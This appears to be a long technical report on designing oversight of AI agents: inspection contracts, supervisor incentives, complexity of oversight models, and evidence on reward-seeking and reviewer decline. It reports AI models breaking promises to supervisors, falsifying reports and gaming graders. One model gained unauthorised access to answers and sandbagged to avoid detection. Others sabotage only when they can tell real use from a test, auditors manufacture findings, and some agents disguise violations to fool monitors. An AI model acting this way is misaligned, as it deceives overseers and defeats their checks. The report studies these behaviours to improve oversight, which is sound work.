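A flat price doesn't stop an operator from secretly using a cheaper model. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that start with a cheap signal of quality, such as the length of an answer or the result of a few tests. The contract states which signals lead to a costly inspection. It also states what the company pays without an inspection and after each inspection result, and these payments can't be negative.

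The cost of inspection can use up the whole benefit of a contract. In one example, a good model costs the operator 1 to run and produces work worth 2, while a bad model costs nothing and produces nothing. The cheap signal doesn't reveal which model is running, and an inspection costs 1. To get good work, the company must pay 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, so it gains nothing.

Random inspection seems to solve this problem. If the company inspects a share $x$ of jobs and pays $1/x$ for each job that passes, and nothing for the rest, the operator still earns 1 on average for each good job.

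| Chance of inspection | Payment for passing | Expected payment | Expected inspection cost | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The company can always do better by inspecting less often and paying more when it does inspect, so there is no best contract. It can't stop inspecting altogether, because then it would never pay and the operator would have no reason to use the good model. Contracts with very rare inspections and very large rewards are also unrealistic. Few companies could promise such rewards, and an operator that dislikes risk would refuse to work for a tiny chance of one.

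Saig and colleagues show that either of two restrictions guarantees that a best contract exists:

- *Inspection can only lower the payment.* The company must then pay at least as much for work it doesn't inspect. In the example, inspecting half of the jobs would mean paying 2 for every job, and the company would lose 0.5.
- *The company can't commit to an inspection probability.* It inspects only if this costs no more than skipping the inspection. The payment for uninspected work must therefore be high enough to make inspection worthwhile.

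Under either restriction, the company can at best break even in this example. Random inspection can still help in other cases. If the work were worth 6 and an inspection cost 4, the company would gain 1 by inspecting every job. Under the first restriction, it could gain 2 by inspecting a random half of the jobs and paying 2 for each one that is good or uninspected. Random inspection can save at most the cost of inspecting every job.

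The paper also calculated contracts from data on real models. One example used three older OpenAI models to answer questions. Under the best contract, the company inspected only short answers. It paid \$0.47 for a short answer if people preferred it to a reference answer, and \$0.03 for a long answer without inspection. Length was a useful signal because the cheapest model tended to write longer answers than the most expensive one. Assuming that a preferred answer was worth \$2, the company gained \$1.00 per answer, 14% more than with the best contract that didn't depend on length.

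In a coding example, the company first ran two tests and could then run eight more. Under the best contract, it ran the extra tests after two passes when tests were cheap, after two failures when they were more expensive, and not at all when they were very expensive. Running the extra tests after two failures is probably cheaper because the model the company wants to pay for rarely fails both of the first tests.

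### A constant cost of verification

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a simpler contract that gives the operator a share $\alpha$ of the value of its work. The operator secretly chooses a model and how many tokens of text, $x$, the model generates while reasoning. The value of the work is $M(1 - e^{-kx})$, where $M$ is the most the model can achieve and $k$ sets how quickly the value approaches $M$ as $x$ grows. This is the same curve as the first formula for a reviewer's effort.

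If each token costs $c_t$, the operator does no work unless its share is above $\tau = c_t/(Mk)$. Above that, the value of the work is $M(1 - \tau/\alpha)$. The company keeps $(1-\alpha)M(1-\tau/\alpha)$, which is highest when

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\tau}.$$

For example, if $\tau = 0.04$, the company should offer 20%. The work then reaches 80% of its maximum value, and the company keeps $0.64M$.

Now suppose the company pays a fixed amount to verify every job. This lowers its profit by the same amount whatever share it offers, so the best share is still 20%. But the contract is worthwhile only if verification costs less than

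$$M(1-\sqrt{\tau})^2,$$

or $0.64M$ in the example. If tokens were more expensive and $\tau$ were 0.25, the best share would be 50% and the limit would fall to $0.25M$. A company that finds verification too expensive can't fix the problem by changing the operator's share.

When the operator can choose between models, a larger share can lead it to switch to a better one, so the company may do best to offer just enough to cause the switch. Sreenivas and Larson tested this prediction with small open models and a learning algorithm as the operator. With two Llama models on mathematics problems, the theory predicted a switch at a share of 0.37, and the algorithm learned to switch at 0.41.

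The result about verification assumes that the company checks every job at the same cost. If low-quality work is cheaper to check, for example because bad code crashes at once, the cost of checking depends on the operator's effort and the best share changes. The company might also check only some jobs, which would raise the questions about commitment again.

### Paying a supervisor for a team of agents

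A company with many agents may be able to measure only their combined output. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how many agents such a company should use and how to pay them. The agents are identical, dislike risk and choose how much effort to exert, with extra effort becoming steadily more burdensome. The company sees the team's total output plus random noise, and the variance of the noise grows faster than the size of the team. Each agent receives a fixed amount, which may be negative, plus a bonus proportional to measured output.

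Ray suggests that an AI agent might dislike risk because a very low payoff could use up the agent's budget and force it to shut down.

A larger bonus brings more effort but also exposes the agents to more noise, which the company has to compensate them for. Suppose the variance of this noise grows with the square of team size, the best team size is ten, and the best bonus for each agent is half the value of any extra output. If the variance then becomes four times as large and the company keeps all ten agents, the best bonus falls to a fifth of the value of extra output. But the company does better to cut the team to five. Because a smaller team is easier to measure, this returns the variance to its original level, and the best bonus remains half the value of extra output.

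The offset is exact only if variance is proportional to a fixed power of team size. Otherwise, the best bonus falls, but by less than with a fixed team. The abstract on Ray's journal page presents constant incentives as a general result and doesn't mention this condition.

Ray then adds an AI supervisor that can spend resources on reducing the noise. The company can't see how much the supervisor spends, so it pays the supervisor a bonus based on the team's measured output. The supervisor monitors because it dislikes risk, and better monitoring makes its pay vary less without raising the expected amount. Monitoring also reduces the workers' risk, so they need less compensation.

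With a supervisor, the workers' best bonus is again constant under the same condition, but the supervisor's best bonus is proportional to the workers' bonus times the square root of team size. If variance grows with the square of team size, making the noise four times as large shrinks the best team to a quarter of its size and halves the supervisor's bonus. The supervisor's incentives weaken as measurement becomes harder because it has fewer agents to monitor.

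Hiring a supervisor is worthwhile only when measurements are moderately noisy. An automatic system is good enough when measurements are accurate, and motivating the supervisor costs too much when they are very noisy.

Ray's results come from formulas and simulations rather than data on real agents. They cover how hard agents work, but not whether they cheat or make mistakes. The most fragile assumption is that the supervisor dislikes risk. A supervisor that cared only about its average pay would do no monitoring, so the company would have to reward it for the faults it finds and then guard against false alarms and collusion.

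## Keeping the model solvable

Most oversight models have short formulas only because they leave things out. If a company put everything it knows into a model, nobody could solve the model exactly. It would have to account for differences in what the agent and the reviewer know, such as code the reviewer hasn't read or customers the agent doesn't know. It would also have to include new changes built on earlier faults, and many agents working at once.

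### Where the difficulty comes from

The model stays manageable if lasting consequences are its only complication. If one decision maker sees everything relevant, she can start from the last change and work backwards, finding the best choice in each possible situation.

Hidden information makes this much harder, because the best choice can depend on everything a player has seen. Suppose each change looks either routine or shaky to the agent, which then decides whether to ask for review. A full plan for three changes needs a decision for each of the $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ possible histories, so there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ plans. For ten changes, the number of plans has 616 digits.

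A single player can summarise its history as a *belief*, a probability for each thing it can't see. When both sides have private information, the agent also has to consider what the reviewer believes, which depends on what she has seen and how she expects the agent to behave.

Beliefs also change with every action. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, the warehouse robot's request changes what the operator believes about later grabs. Tong could solve only a single round exactly, even though nothing physical carries over between rounds. The version with lasting physical effects is unsolved.

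Extra agents multiply the options. With five possible actions each, two agents have 25 combinations, ten have about 9.8 million and twenty have about 95 trillion, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*

### Known complexity results

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the worst-case work grows with the size of the problem. The central result for oversight comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002), which studies players who share a goal but make separate observations. The table combines its results with one from Garber and colleagues and several that Garrido-Merchán collects. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

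| Problem | Complexity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One decision maker who sees everything | P-complete | A fast method exists |
| One decision maker with partial information | PSPACE-complete | Probably no fast method; known exact ones take exponential time |
| Two or more players with a shared goal and separate observations | NEXP-complete | Certainly no fast method; probably doubly exponential time |
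| The same, with no last round | Undecidable | No method works in every case |
| One-round off-switch game with private information | NP-complete | A proposed solution is easy to check but probably hard to find |
| Equilibrium of a one-round game between two players with different aims | PPAD-complete | An equilibrium always exists but is probably hard to find in large games |
| Best commitment against one known type of opponent | P | A fast method exists |
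| Best commitment against several possible types | NP-hard | Probably no fast method |

The first three rows assume fewer rounds than there are possible states of the world.

Bernstein and colleagues prove the result in the third row with a puzzle about covering a huge grid with tiles so that all neighbours match. In the corresponding game, each of two players sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it without consulting the other. They lose if the two tiles couldn't belong to the same valid tiling. They can be sure of not losing only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid, so finding their best plan is as hard as solving the puzzle.

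This applies directly to oversight. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an AI that helps a human when each sees only part of the world and only the human knows the goal. Such games are computationally equivalent to the two-player version of the problem in the third row, so planning can be very hard even when the agent cooperates perfectly.

These are worst cases, and small problems are often solvable. In the off-switch game, we can try every policy for the human and work out the agent's best reply to each. If the human can make 20 different observations, she has about a million policies, which a computer can check quickly. With 100 observations, she has about $10^{30}$, which is too many to check.

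Restricting the problem can also make it easier to solve. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify classes of problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, including some in which the players' observations are independent. According to Garrido-Merchán, sharing every observation removes the extra difficulty of having separate players. Just letting the players communicate may not remove it, since Goldman and Zilberstein found that communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they studied. This is probably because the players then have to work out what is worth saying.

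The model is also easier to solve when observations reveal a lot about what is hidden. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) cites methods for a single decision maker that, in this case, take only slightly longer than a fast method would.

An approximate solution may still be useful when a model can't be solved exactly. *The Oversight Game* cites AssistanceZero, a system that learned to assist effectively in a Minecraft environment with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

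### Eight common simplifications

| Simplification | What modellers can then solve | What disappears | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes per action | Expected values from one success probability | Partly correct work, and faults of differing severity | The running example |
| Independent errors | Joint miss rates, by multiplying | Shared blind spots | Panels of monitors |
| Concave detection formula | One best level of effort | Reviews that find nothing until the reviewer understands the code | *Delegation and Verification Under AI* |
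| Utility linear in delegation | The best share to delegate, which is all or nothing | Gradual changes in how much people delegate | *Delegation and Verification Under AI* |
| Shared reward | Stable pairs of policies that separate learners can find | Conflicts of interest | *The Oversight Game* |
| No persistent physical state | Exact thresholds for one round | Damage that builds up | *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game* |
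| Continuum of small agents | Each agent's best response to the overall level of violations | Single agents that matter, and copies that act together | Kolokoltsov and Yang |
| Linear ability curves | Predicted win rates for future models | Agents that learn to beat one monitor without becoming more capable in general | *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* |

Some authors measure how much error a simplification introduces. Kolokoltsov and Yang prove that their solution for infinitely many agents is nearly an equilibrium for $N$ agents, with an error roughly proportional to $1/N$, so the error for 1,000 agents is about a tenth of the error for 100. The result applies only to agents that decide separately, which copies of one model may not do.

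*Delegation and Verification Under AI* relaxes its assumptions one at a time. The results change little if workers can reuse part of a faulty AI output, so that redoing a task costs 20% less. In the earlier worked example, the good checker's effort rises only from 0.68 to 0.72.

Another of the paper's extensions splits checking into several rounds that catch errors independently. The independence assumption can conflict with the detection formula. Under $1 - 1/(1+s)$, four units of effort catch 80% of faults, while two independent rounds of two units each would catch $1 - (1/3)^2 \approx 89\%$. But if the formula holds because some faults are harder to find than others, those faults are still hard to find in the second round, and the two rounds together catch 80%, the same as one long round.

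### Testing a simplification

To test a simplification, put the missing feature back in its simplest form and see whether the advice changes. The running example treats all faults as equally costly, at $L = 60$. Suppose instead that half cost 20 and half cost 100, and that the monitor catches 90% of the minor ones but only 70% of the serious ones. The average cost is still 60 and the average detection probability is still 80%, but the loss that review averts per change falls from 4.80 to

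$$0.1 \times (0.5 \times 0.9 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 100) = 4.40.$$

Review costs 4.45 per change, including good work lost to false alarms, so the company should now stop reviewing. The simplification does harm only because the monitor is better at catching one kind of fault than the other, so the company should measure $d$ separately for serious faults.

The assumption that monitors' errors are independent can fail the same test. Suppose a second monitor costs 0.2 per change and has the same $d$ and $f$ as the first. If their errors are independent, adding the second monitor gains 0.33 per change. If their misses have a correlation above 0.35, adding it produces a net loss. Kohli's nine language models had an average error correlation of 0.39.

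### Break-even values

The inputs need testing too. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Value used | Reviewing stops paying when it is | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability $d$ | 0.80 | below 0.74 | −7% |
| Loss from a missed fault $L$ | 60 | below 55.6 | −7% |
| Share of faulty changes $1-p$ | 10% | below 9.3% ($p$ above 0.907) | −7% |
| Review cost $c$ | 4 | above 4.35 | +9% |
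| False-alarm probability $f$ | 0.05 | above 0.089 | +78% |
| Value of a correct change $V$ | 10 | above 17.8 | +78% |

Small errors in any of four of the six inputs could reverse the advice to review. The company can be quite wrong about $f$ or $V$ without changing its decision, so it should spend its measurement budget on the other four.

A table like this can make the advice look safer than it is, because several inputs may be wrong at once. If $d$ is 0.77 and $L$ is 57.5, each is only about 4% below its original value and neither has passed its own break-even point, but together they reverse the advice. Reporting the combined condition is better. With the other inputs fixed, review pays if $d \times L$ is above 44.5, and the company's estimate is 48.

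A break-even value is most useful when compared with the range of plausible values. If the company measured $d$ by checking 40 faulty changes, of which the monitor caught 32, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 90%. The break-even value of 74% is well inside that interval, so the company can't tell from these data whether $d$ is above or below break-even.

The report should also state what a wrong choice would cost. Over that range of $d$, it costs at most 0.95 per change, but if $L$ could be anywhere from 30 to 120, it could cost up to 5.15. A better estimate of $L$ would then be worth more than a better estimate of $d$, although both have the same relative break-even point.

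### When to simulate

When several inputs are uncertain, a simple simulation can draw values for all of them and count how often each decision is best. If $d$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 65% to 90%, and $L$ anywhere from 40 to 80, review is the better choice in about 55% of draws and gains 0.20 per change on average.

Simulation is also the better tool when a feature changes the advice but including it leaves no usable formula. Examples are reviewers who rush as their queue grows, and agents that change their strategy as they learn. Shang and colleagues used simulation to find profitable ways to cheat that their theory of audits had missed.

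The modeller should first run the simulation on a case with a known formula and check that the answers match, then add one feature at a time. A simulation covers only the numbers and strategies that somebody thought to try, so failing to find a profitable way to cheat doesn't prove that none exists.

### The debate over small models

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that even very simple models are useful because they make assumptions explicit, so people can notice the unrealistic ones. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times, then uses it 10,000 times if it sees no sabotage. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned and would like to sabotage code.

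The informal argument for safety is that a malicious AI would have failed at least one of the tests. The strength of this argument depends on what a misaligned AI is like. The last row applies the model to an AI that never recognises a test but can, 1% of the time, tell for certain that it is in real use.

| Assumption about a misaligned AI | Chance of passing | Sabotaged outputs if it passes |
|---|---|---|
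| Sabotages a fixed 1% of outputs | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate but can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 10 |
| Always knows which is which | 100% | 10,000 |
| Sometimes knows that it is in real use | 100% | 100 |

Under the first assumption, passing lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. Under the last two, passing is no evidence, and the company should still put the chance at 50%. In the last row, the AI does best to behave well whenever it is unsure, and running more tests doesn't help.

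Kovařík and colleagues also give the main argument against small models, which is that readers may believe results that hold only in the model. Someone who saw only the second row might conclude that enough tests can make the harm as small as we like. That would be wrong if the AI can sabotage code in ways the tests don't detect, or can sometimes distinguish real use from a test. There are also many possible models, and any of them may omit something important without practitioners noticing. The paper recommends using models to examine specific safety arguments, and using experiments on real systems to choose the models' assumptions.

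Modellers can also undervalue a safeguard if they use a small model to study it in isolation. For example, a modeller who left commitment out of the inspection game would overestimate the company's losses about fivefold.

These objections are strongest when someone quotes a number from a small model as a forecast. The 37% in the table, for example, is not an estimate of how often any real AI would pass. The objections are weaker when the model is used to find which assumption a safety argument depends on. For the coding assistant, the comparison suggests checking whether the AI can tell real use from a test before running another thousand tests.

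## Checking whether agents and reviewers behave as assumed

The inspection game assumes that an agent weighs what it gains from a violation against what it expects to lose. But training may have given an AI agent fixed habits that don't depend on rewards or inspections. In that case, the company needs only the model that treats violations as chance events. To find out which assumption holds, researchers have to change what an agent expects to gain or lose and see whether its behaviour changes.

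### Agents and rewards

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran this kind of experiment on four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The checkpoints came from a run that trained for capability and included no safety training. To change what each checkpoint believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, the researchers trained the checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that presented the grader's preferences as fact. Stating the preferences in the prompt might not work, because a capable model may take the statement for a test.

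In early trials, models that learned one party's preference often attributed it to other parties too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and a second party opposite preferences, then trained one copy of the model on these preferences and another on the reverse. The difference between the two copies shows how far the model favours the grader. As a check, they applied the method to three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

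In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

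Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also taught the models harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between other parties changed much less. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main tests.

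The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A company can't assume that its agent seeks reward just because the agent was trained with rewards.

### How rewarded habits spread

A behaviour that is rare early in training can become common later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics to predict this from how common the behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much advantage the reward gives it. In the simplest model of this kind, each training step multiplies the odds of the behaviour by a constant. If a form of cheating starts in one answer in 1,000 and its odds grow by 5% per step, it appears in about 1% of answers after 50 steps, 12% after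 100 and 60% after 150. An audit at step 50 would therefore greatly underestimate how often the finished agent cheats.

The Beam report provides some evidence for this approach. A related equation, fitted to a single training run, predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

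Variety in the training tasks may be one source of pressure toward reward-seeking. Working out what the grader will reward can raise an agent's reward in every task, while a habit suited to one kind of task helps only with that kind. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even when it starts out very rare. This is still a hypothesis about real models.

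Flaws in training tasks can also teach models to cheat. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained on four games with loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward, often learned to exploit them without being told to. Learning to cheat may also make a model more sensitive to its grader in general. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat, changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

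AI auditors also respond to their rewards, sometimes in ways that make their audits less reliable. In the solver-auditor experiments, one auditor stopped flagging almost entirely. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors to investigate models for hidden bad behaviour. Under two simple reward schemes, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions they hadn't established.

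Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and made half of the training cases innocent. The resulting auditor, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false positives. They found that the innocent cases were necessary to keep false alarms low. A company should therefore measure an auditor's $f$ again whenever its training changes.

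### Agents and the chance of detection

Højmark and colleagues changed what the models thought the grader rewarded, but not how likely they thought detection was. The results therefore support the general idea that some agents respond to incentives, but they don't show that any agent compares $g$ with $xdP$.

They do cite one incident from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It responded to the risk of detection by hiding the violation instead of complying.

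The simple inspection game does not let the agent disguise a violation. Suppose the coding agent can disguise a faked fix, which lowers its payoff by 0.5 and cuts the detection probability from 0.8 to 0.4. If the company inspects a fraction $x$ of changes, a disguised violation is worth $1.5 - 4x$ to the agent, so the company must inspect 37.5% of changes, rather than 25%, to deter it. If the company measures the detection probability on undisguised violations, it will inspect too few changes.

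The invented-document method could test how agents respond to inspection. Researchers could teach four groups of copies of an agent that the company inspects 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of changes, with one rate per group, then count each group's violations. With $g = 2$ and $dP = 8$, a perfectly calculating agent that can't disguise its violations would violate every time at 10% and 20%, and never at 30% and 40%. A gradual decline would mean that the agent responds imperfectly, and no difference between the groups would suggest that inspection doesn't deter it.

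### People in laboratory inspection games

Economists and sociologists have tested the inspection game by having people play versions of it for money in a laboratory, as in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) and *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo and colleagues, 2014). Overall, inspectors inspect less when punishments are higher, as the equilibrium predicts. But offenders respond to higher punishments more than the equilibrium predicts, so the paradox of penalties is weaker in practice than in theory.

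One explanation is that people make mistakes, though fewer when more is at stake. The off-switch section used a curve of this kind for a human who sometimes approves bad actions. Applied to both sides of the inspection game, it gives

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g-xdP)/\beta}}, \qquad x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ydL-c)/\beta}},$$

where $y$ is the violation rate, $x$ is the inspection rate and a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. Game theorists call a solution of these two equations a *quantal response equilibrium*. Here are the solutions for the running example with $\beta = 2$, next to the exact equilibrium:

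| | Penalty 10 | Penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate, exact equilibrium | 25% | 12.5% |
| Violation rate, exact equilibrium | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Inspection rate, with mistakes | 73% | 44% |
| Violation rate, with mistakes | 12.6% | 7.4% |

In the exact equilibrium, the agent is indifferent between its options, so only the company's payoffs determine how often the agent commits violations. Once the agent makes mistakes, its own payoffs matter too, and doubling the penalty cuts violations by about two-fifths. The inspection rates are higher because the company also makes mistakes. Inspecting just breaks even when the violation rate is 8.3%, and at that rate a company that makes mistakes inspects half the time. It inspects more often when the violation rate is 12.6% and slightly less often when it is 7.4%.

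Laboratory studies of people playing for money are weak evidence about how language models behave, so a company shouldn't take its value of $\beta$ from them. It could estimate $\beta$ from the experiment with different inspection rates. Until then, the laboratory results are a reason not to dismiss penalties just because they are useless in the exact equilibrium.

### Over-reliance by human reviewers

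The running example treats $d = 0.8$ as a fixed property of the monitor. Human reviewers are vulnerable to *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied both biases in people overseeing GPT-4.

Their first study gave 192 online participants questions that are hard without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Everyone could talk to the model, and half first had to read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments improved participants' accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

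Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer here. A reviewer who always accepted GPT-4's answer would be right 75% of the time but catch none of its errors. Overall accuracy can also undervalue a useful improvement to the review process. When the AI is right three times out of four, a three-point rise in $d$ and a one-point rise in $f$ cancel out in overall accuracy. In the running example, the same trade would gain 0.09 per change, because missing a fault does much more harm than losing a good change.

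In the second study, participants researched GPT-4's longer answers online, and one group also got research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This casts doubt on both formulas that relate detection to effort, since they assume that more effort always improves detection. A reviewer who searches mainly for confirmation can become less likely to flag a fault after spending more time.

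Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they continued the conversation beyond one exchange. This may be because harder questions lead to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits participants relying on their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the AI when they didn't. Reviewers who use that strategy will catch fewer errors as AI models come to know more than they do.

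They cite a broader review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding people usually lowered its performance. This report counts bad overrides as false alarms, so a company that adds a human reviewer should measure $f$ as well as $d$.

### Reviewers under load

Automation bias gets worse when people have more to think about, according to another review that Recchia and colleagues cite, and AI agents are giving reviewers more to read. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

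As each reviewer's load doubled, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Most of the extra reviews were therefore approvals without comment, which leave the least evidence of careful reading. If reviewers halved their effort on each change, $d$ would fall from 80% to 55% or 67%, depending on which of the two earlier effort formulas is used.

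Reviewers who leave fewer comments haven't necessarily missed more problems. Automated reviewers may have already raised the obvious ones, and a good change needs no comment. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same authors and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging, so reviewers weren't simply approving them without scrutiny.

Other companies show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But by June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes with no trace of AI use and 36% for AI-assisted changes.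 A company that records only whether a review took place would miss most of this decline.

Reviewers also don't always check the riskiest changes most carefully. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Changes written without AI showed the reverse pattern.

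### What a stable revert rate leaves out

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise at the company He and colleagues studied. It is tempting to conclude that reviewers still caught as many faults as before. But a revert happens only if someone notices the fault, traces it to the right change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. If $r$ is the share of missed faults that end this way, then for reviewed changes

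$$\text{revert rate} = (1-p)(1-d)\,r.$$

Very different situations can produce the same rate:

| | Faulty changes | $d$ | Missed faults | $r$ | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Weaker review, better agent | 5% | 60% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Weaker review, fewer faults traced | 10% | 60% | 4% | 25% | 1% |

In the second row, customers are no worse off only because the agent's improvement offsets the reviewers' decline. In the third, twice as many faults reach customers. A fall in $r$ is plausible when fewer people have read the code, or when an AI agent makes it easy to write a quick fix instead of reverting.

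Growth in output also lowers the revert rate, because this month's reverts mostly undo changes from earlier months, when developers made fewer changes. The company's output grew by an average of about 8% a month. If the time to discover a fault were exponentially distributed with a mean of three months, the revert rate would be about 20% lower than with steady output. Missed faults per change could then rise by a quarter without pushing the revert rate above its steady-output level.

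He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change was merged. In that time, the change's author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. They had no data on which files each change touched, so they treat this result as suggestive. They read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data support no stronger conclusion. To measure missed faults, the company would have to re-review a random sample of accepted changes.

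### Detection as agents improve

A reviewer who never tires may still catch less as the agent improves. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning.

Højmark and colleagues give figures that show why checking visible reasoning isn't enough. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without mentioning the grader. They also cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

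Suppose the company's monitor catches 90% of faults when the agent's reasoning reveals them, and 60% from the code alone. If the reasoning reveals two-thirds of faults, $d$ is 0.8, as in the running example. If a new version of the agent reveals only a third, $d$ falls to 0.7, below the 0.74 at which review stops being worthwhile. The monitor has not changed, and the company could not tell from its performance on the old agent's work that $d$ had fallen.

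### Signs in deployment data

A company can check its own records for each of these failures, but most of the failures show up only if it has set up a comparison in advance.

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works equally well when it expects no check | More faults in secretly audited changes than in similar changes it expected someone to review | $p$, separately for each condition |
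| Inspection deters violations as the payoffs imply | Violations hardly differ between groups of changes with different announced inspection rates | $g$ and $P$, or the agent's $\beta$ |
| Violations are equally easy to find | Later investigations keep turning up disguised violations that inspectors had passed | $d$ for disguised violations |
| Reviewers detect faults at a constant rate | They catch fewer planted faults on busy days or late in a session | $d$ as a function of workload |
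| Detection survives an upgrade | The monitor catches fewer of the new agent's faults than of the old one's | $d$ for each version of the agent |
| The auditor reports honestly | Flags increase but experts confirm a smaller share of them | $f$, and the auditor's rewards |

Such comparisons need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in $p$ from 90% to 85%, the company would need to audit about 680 changes in each group. The detection rate is even harder to measure, because only faulty changes provide evidence about it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a random sample of 100 items with only two defects, where one miss changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a sample chosen to include 40 defects, one miss changes it by 2.5 points.

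If the company can re-estimate only one parameter, that should usually be $d$, because an outdated $d$ also distorts the estimate of $p$. Suppose detection has fallen from 80% to 60% while the agent still gets 90% of changes right. The monitor now accepts 89.5% of changes instead of 87.5%. If the company uses the new acceptance rate but the old $d$ in the earlier formula for $p$, it will estimate that the agent's success rate has risen to 92.7%. That is above the review threshold of 90.7%, so the company would mistake the monitor's decline for an improvement in the agent and stop reviewing.
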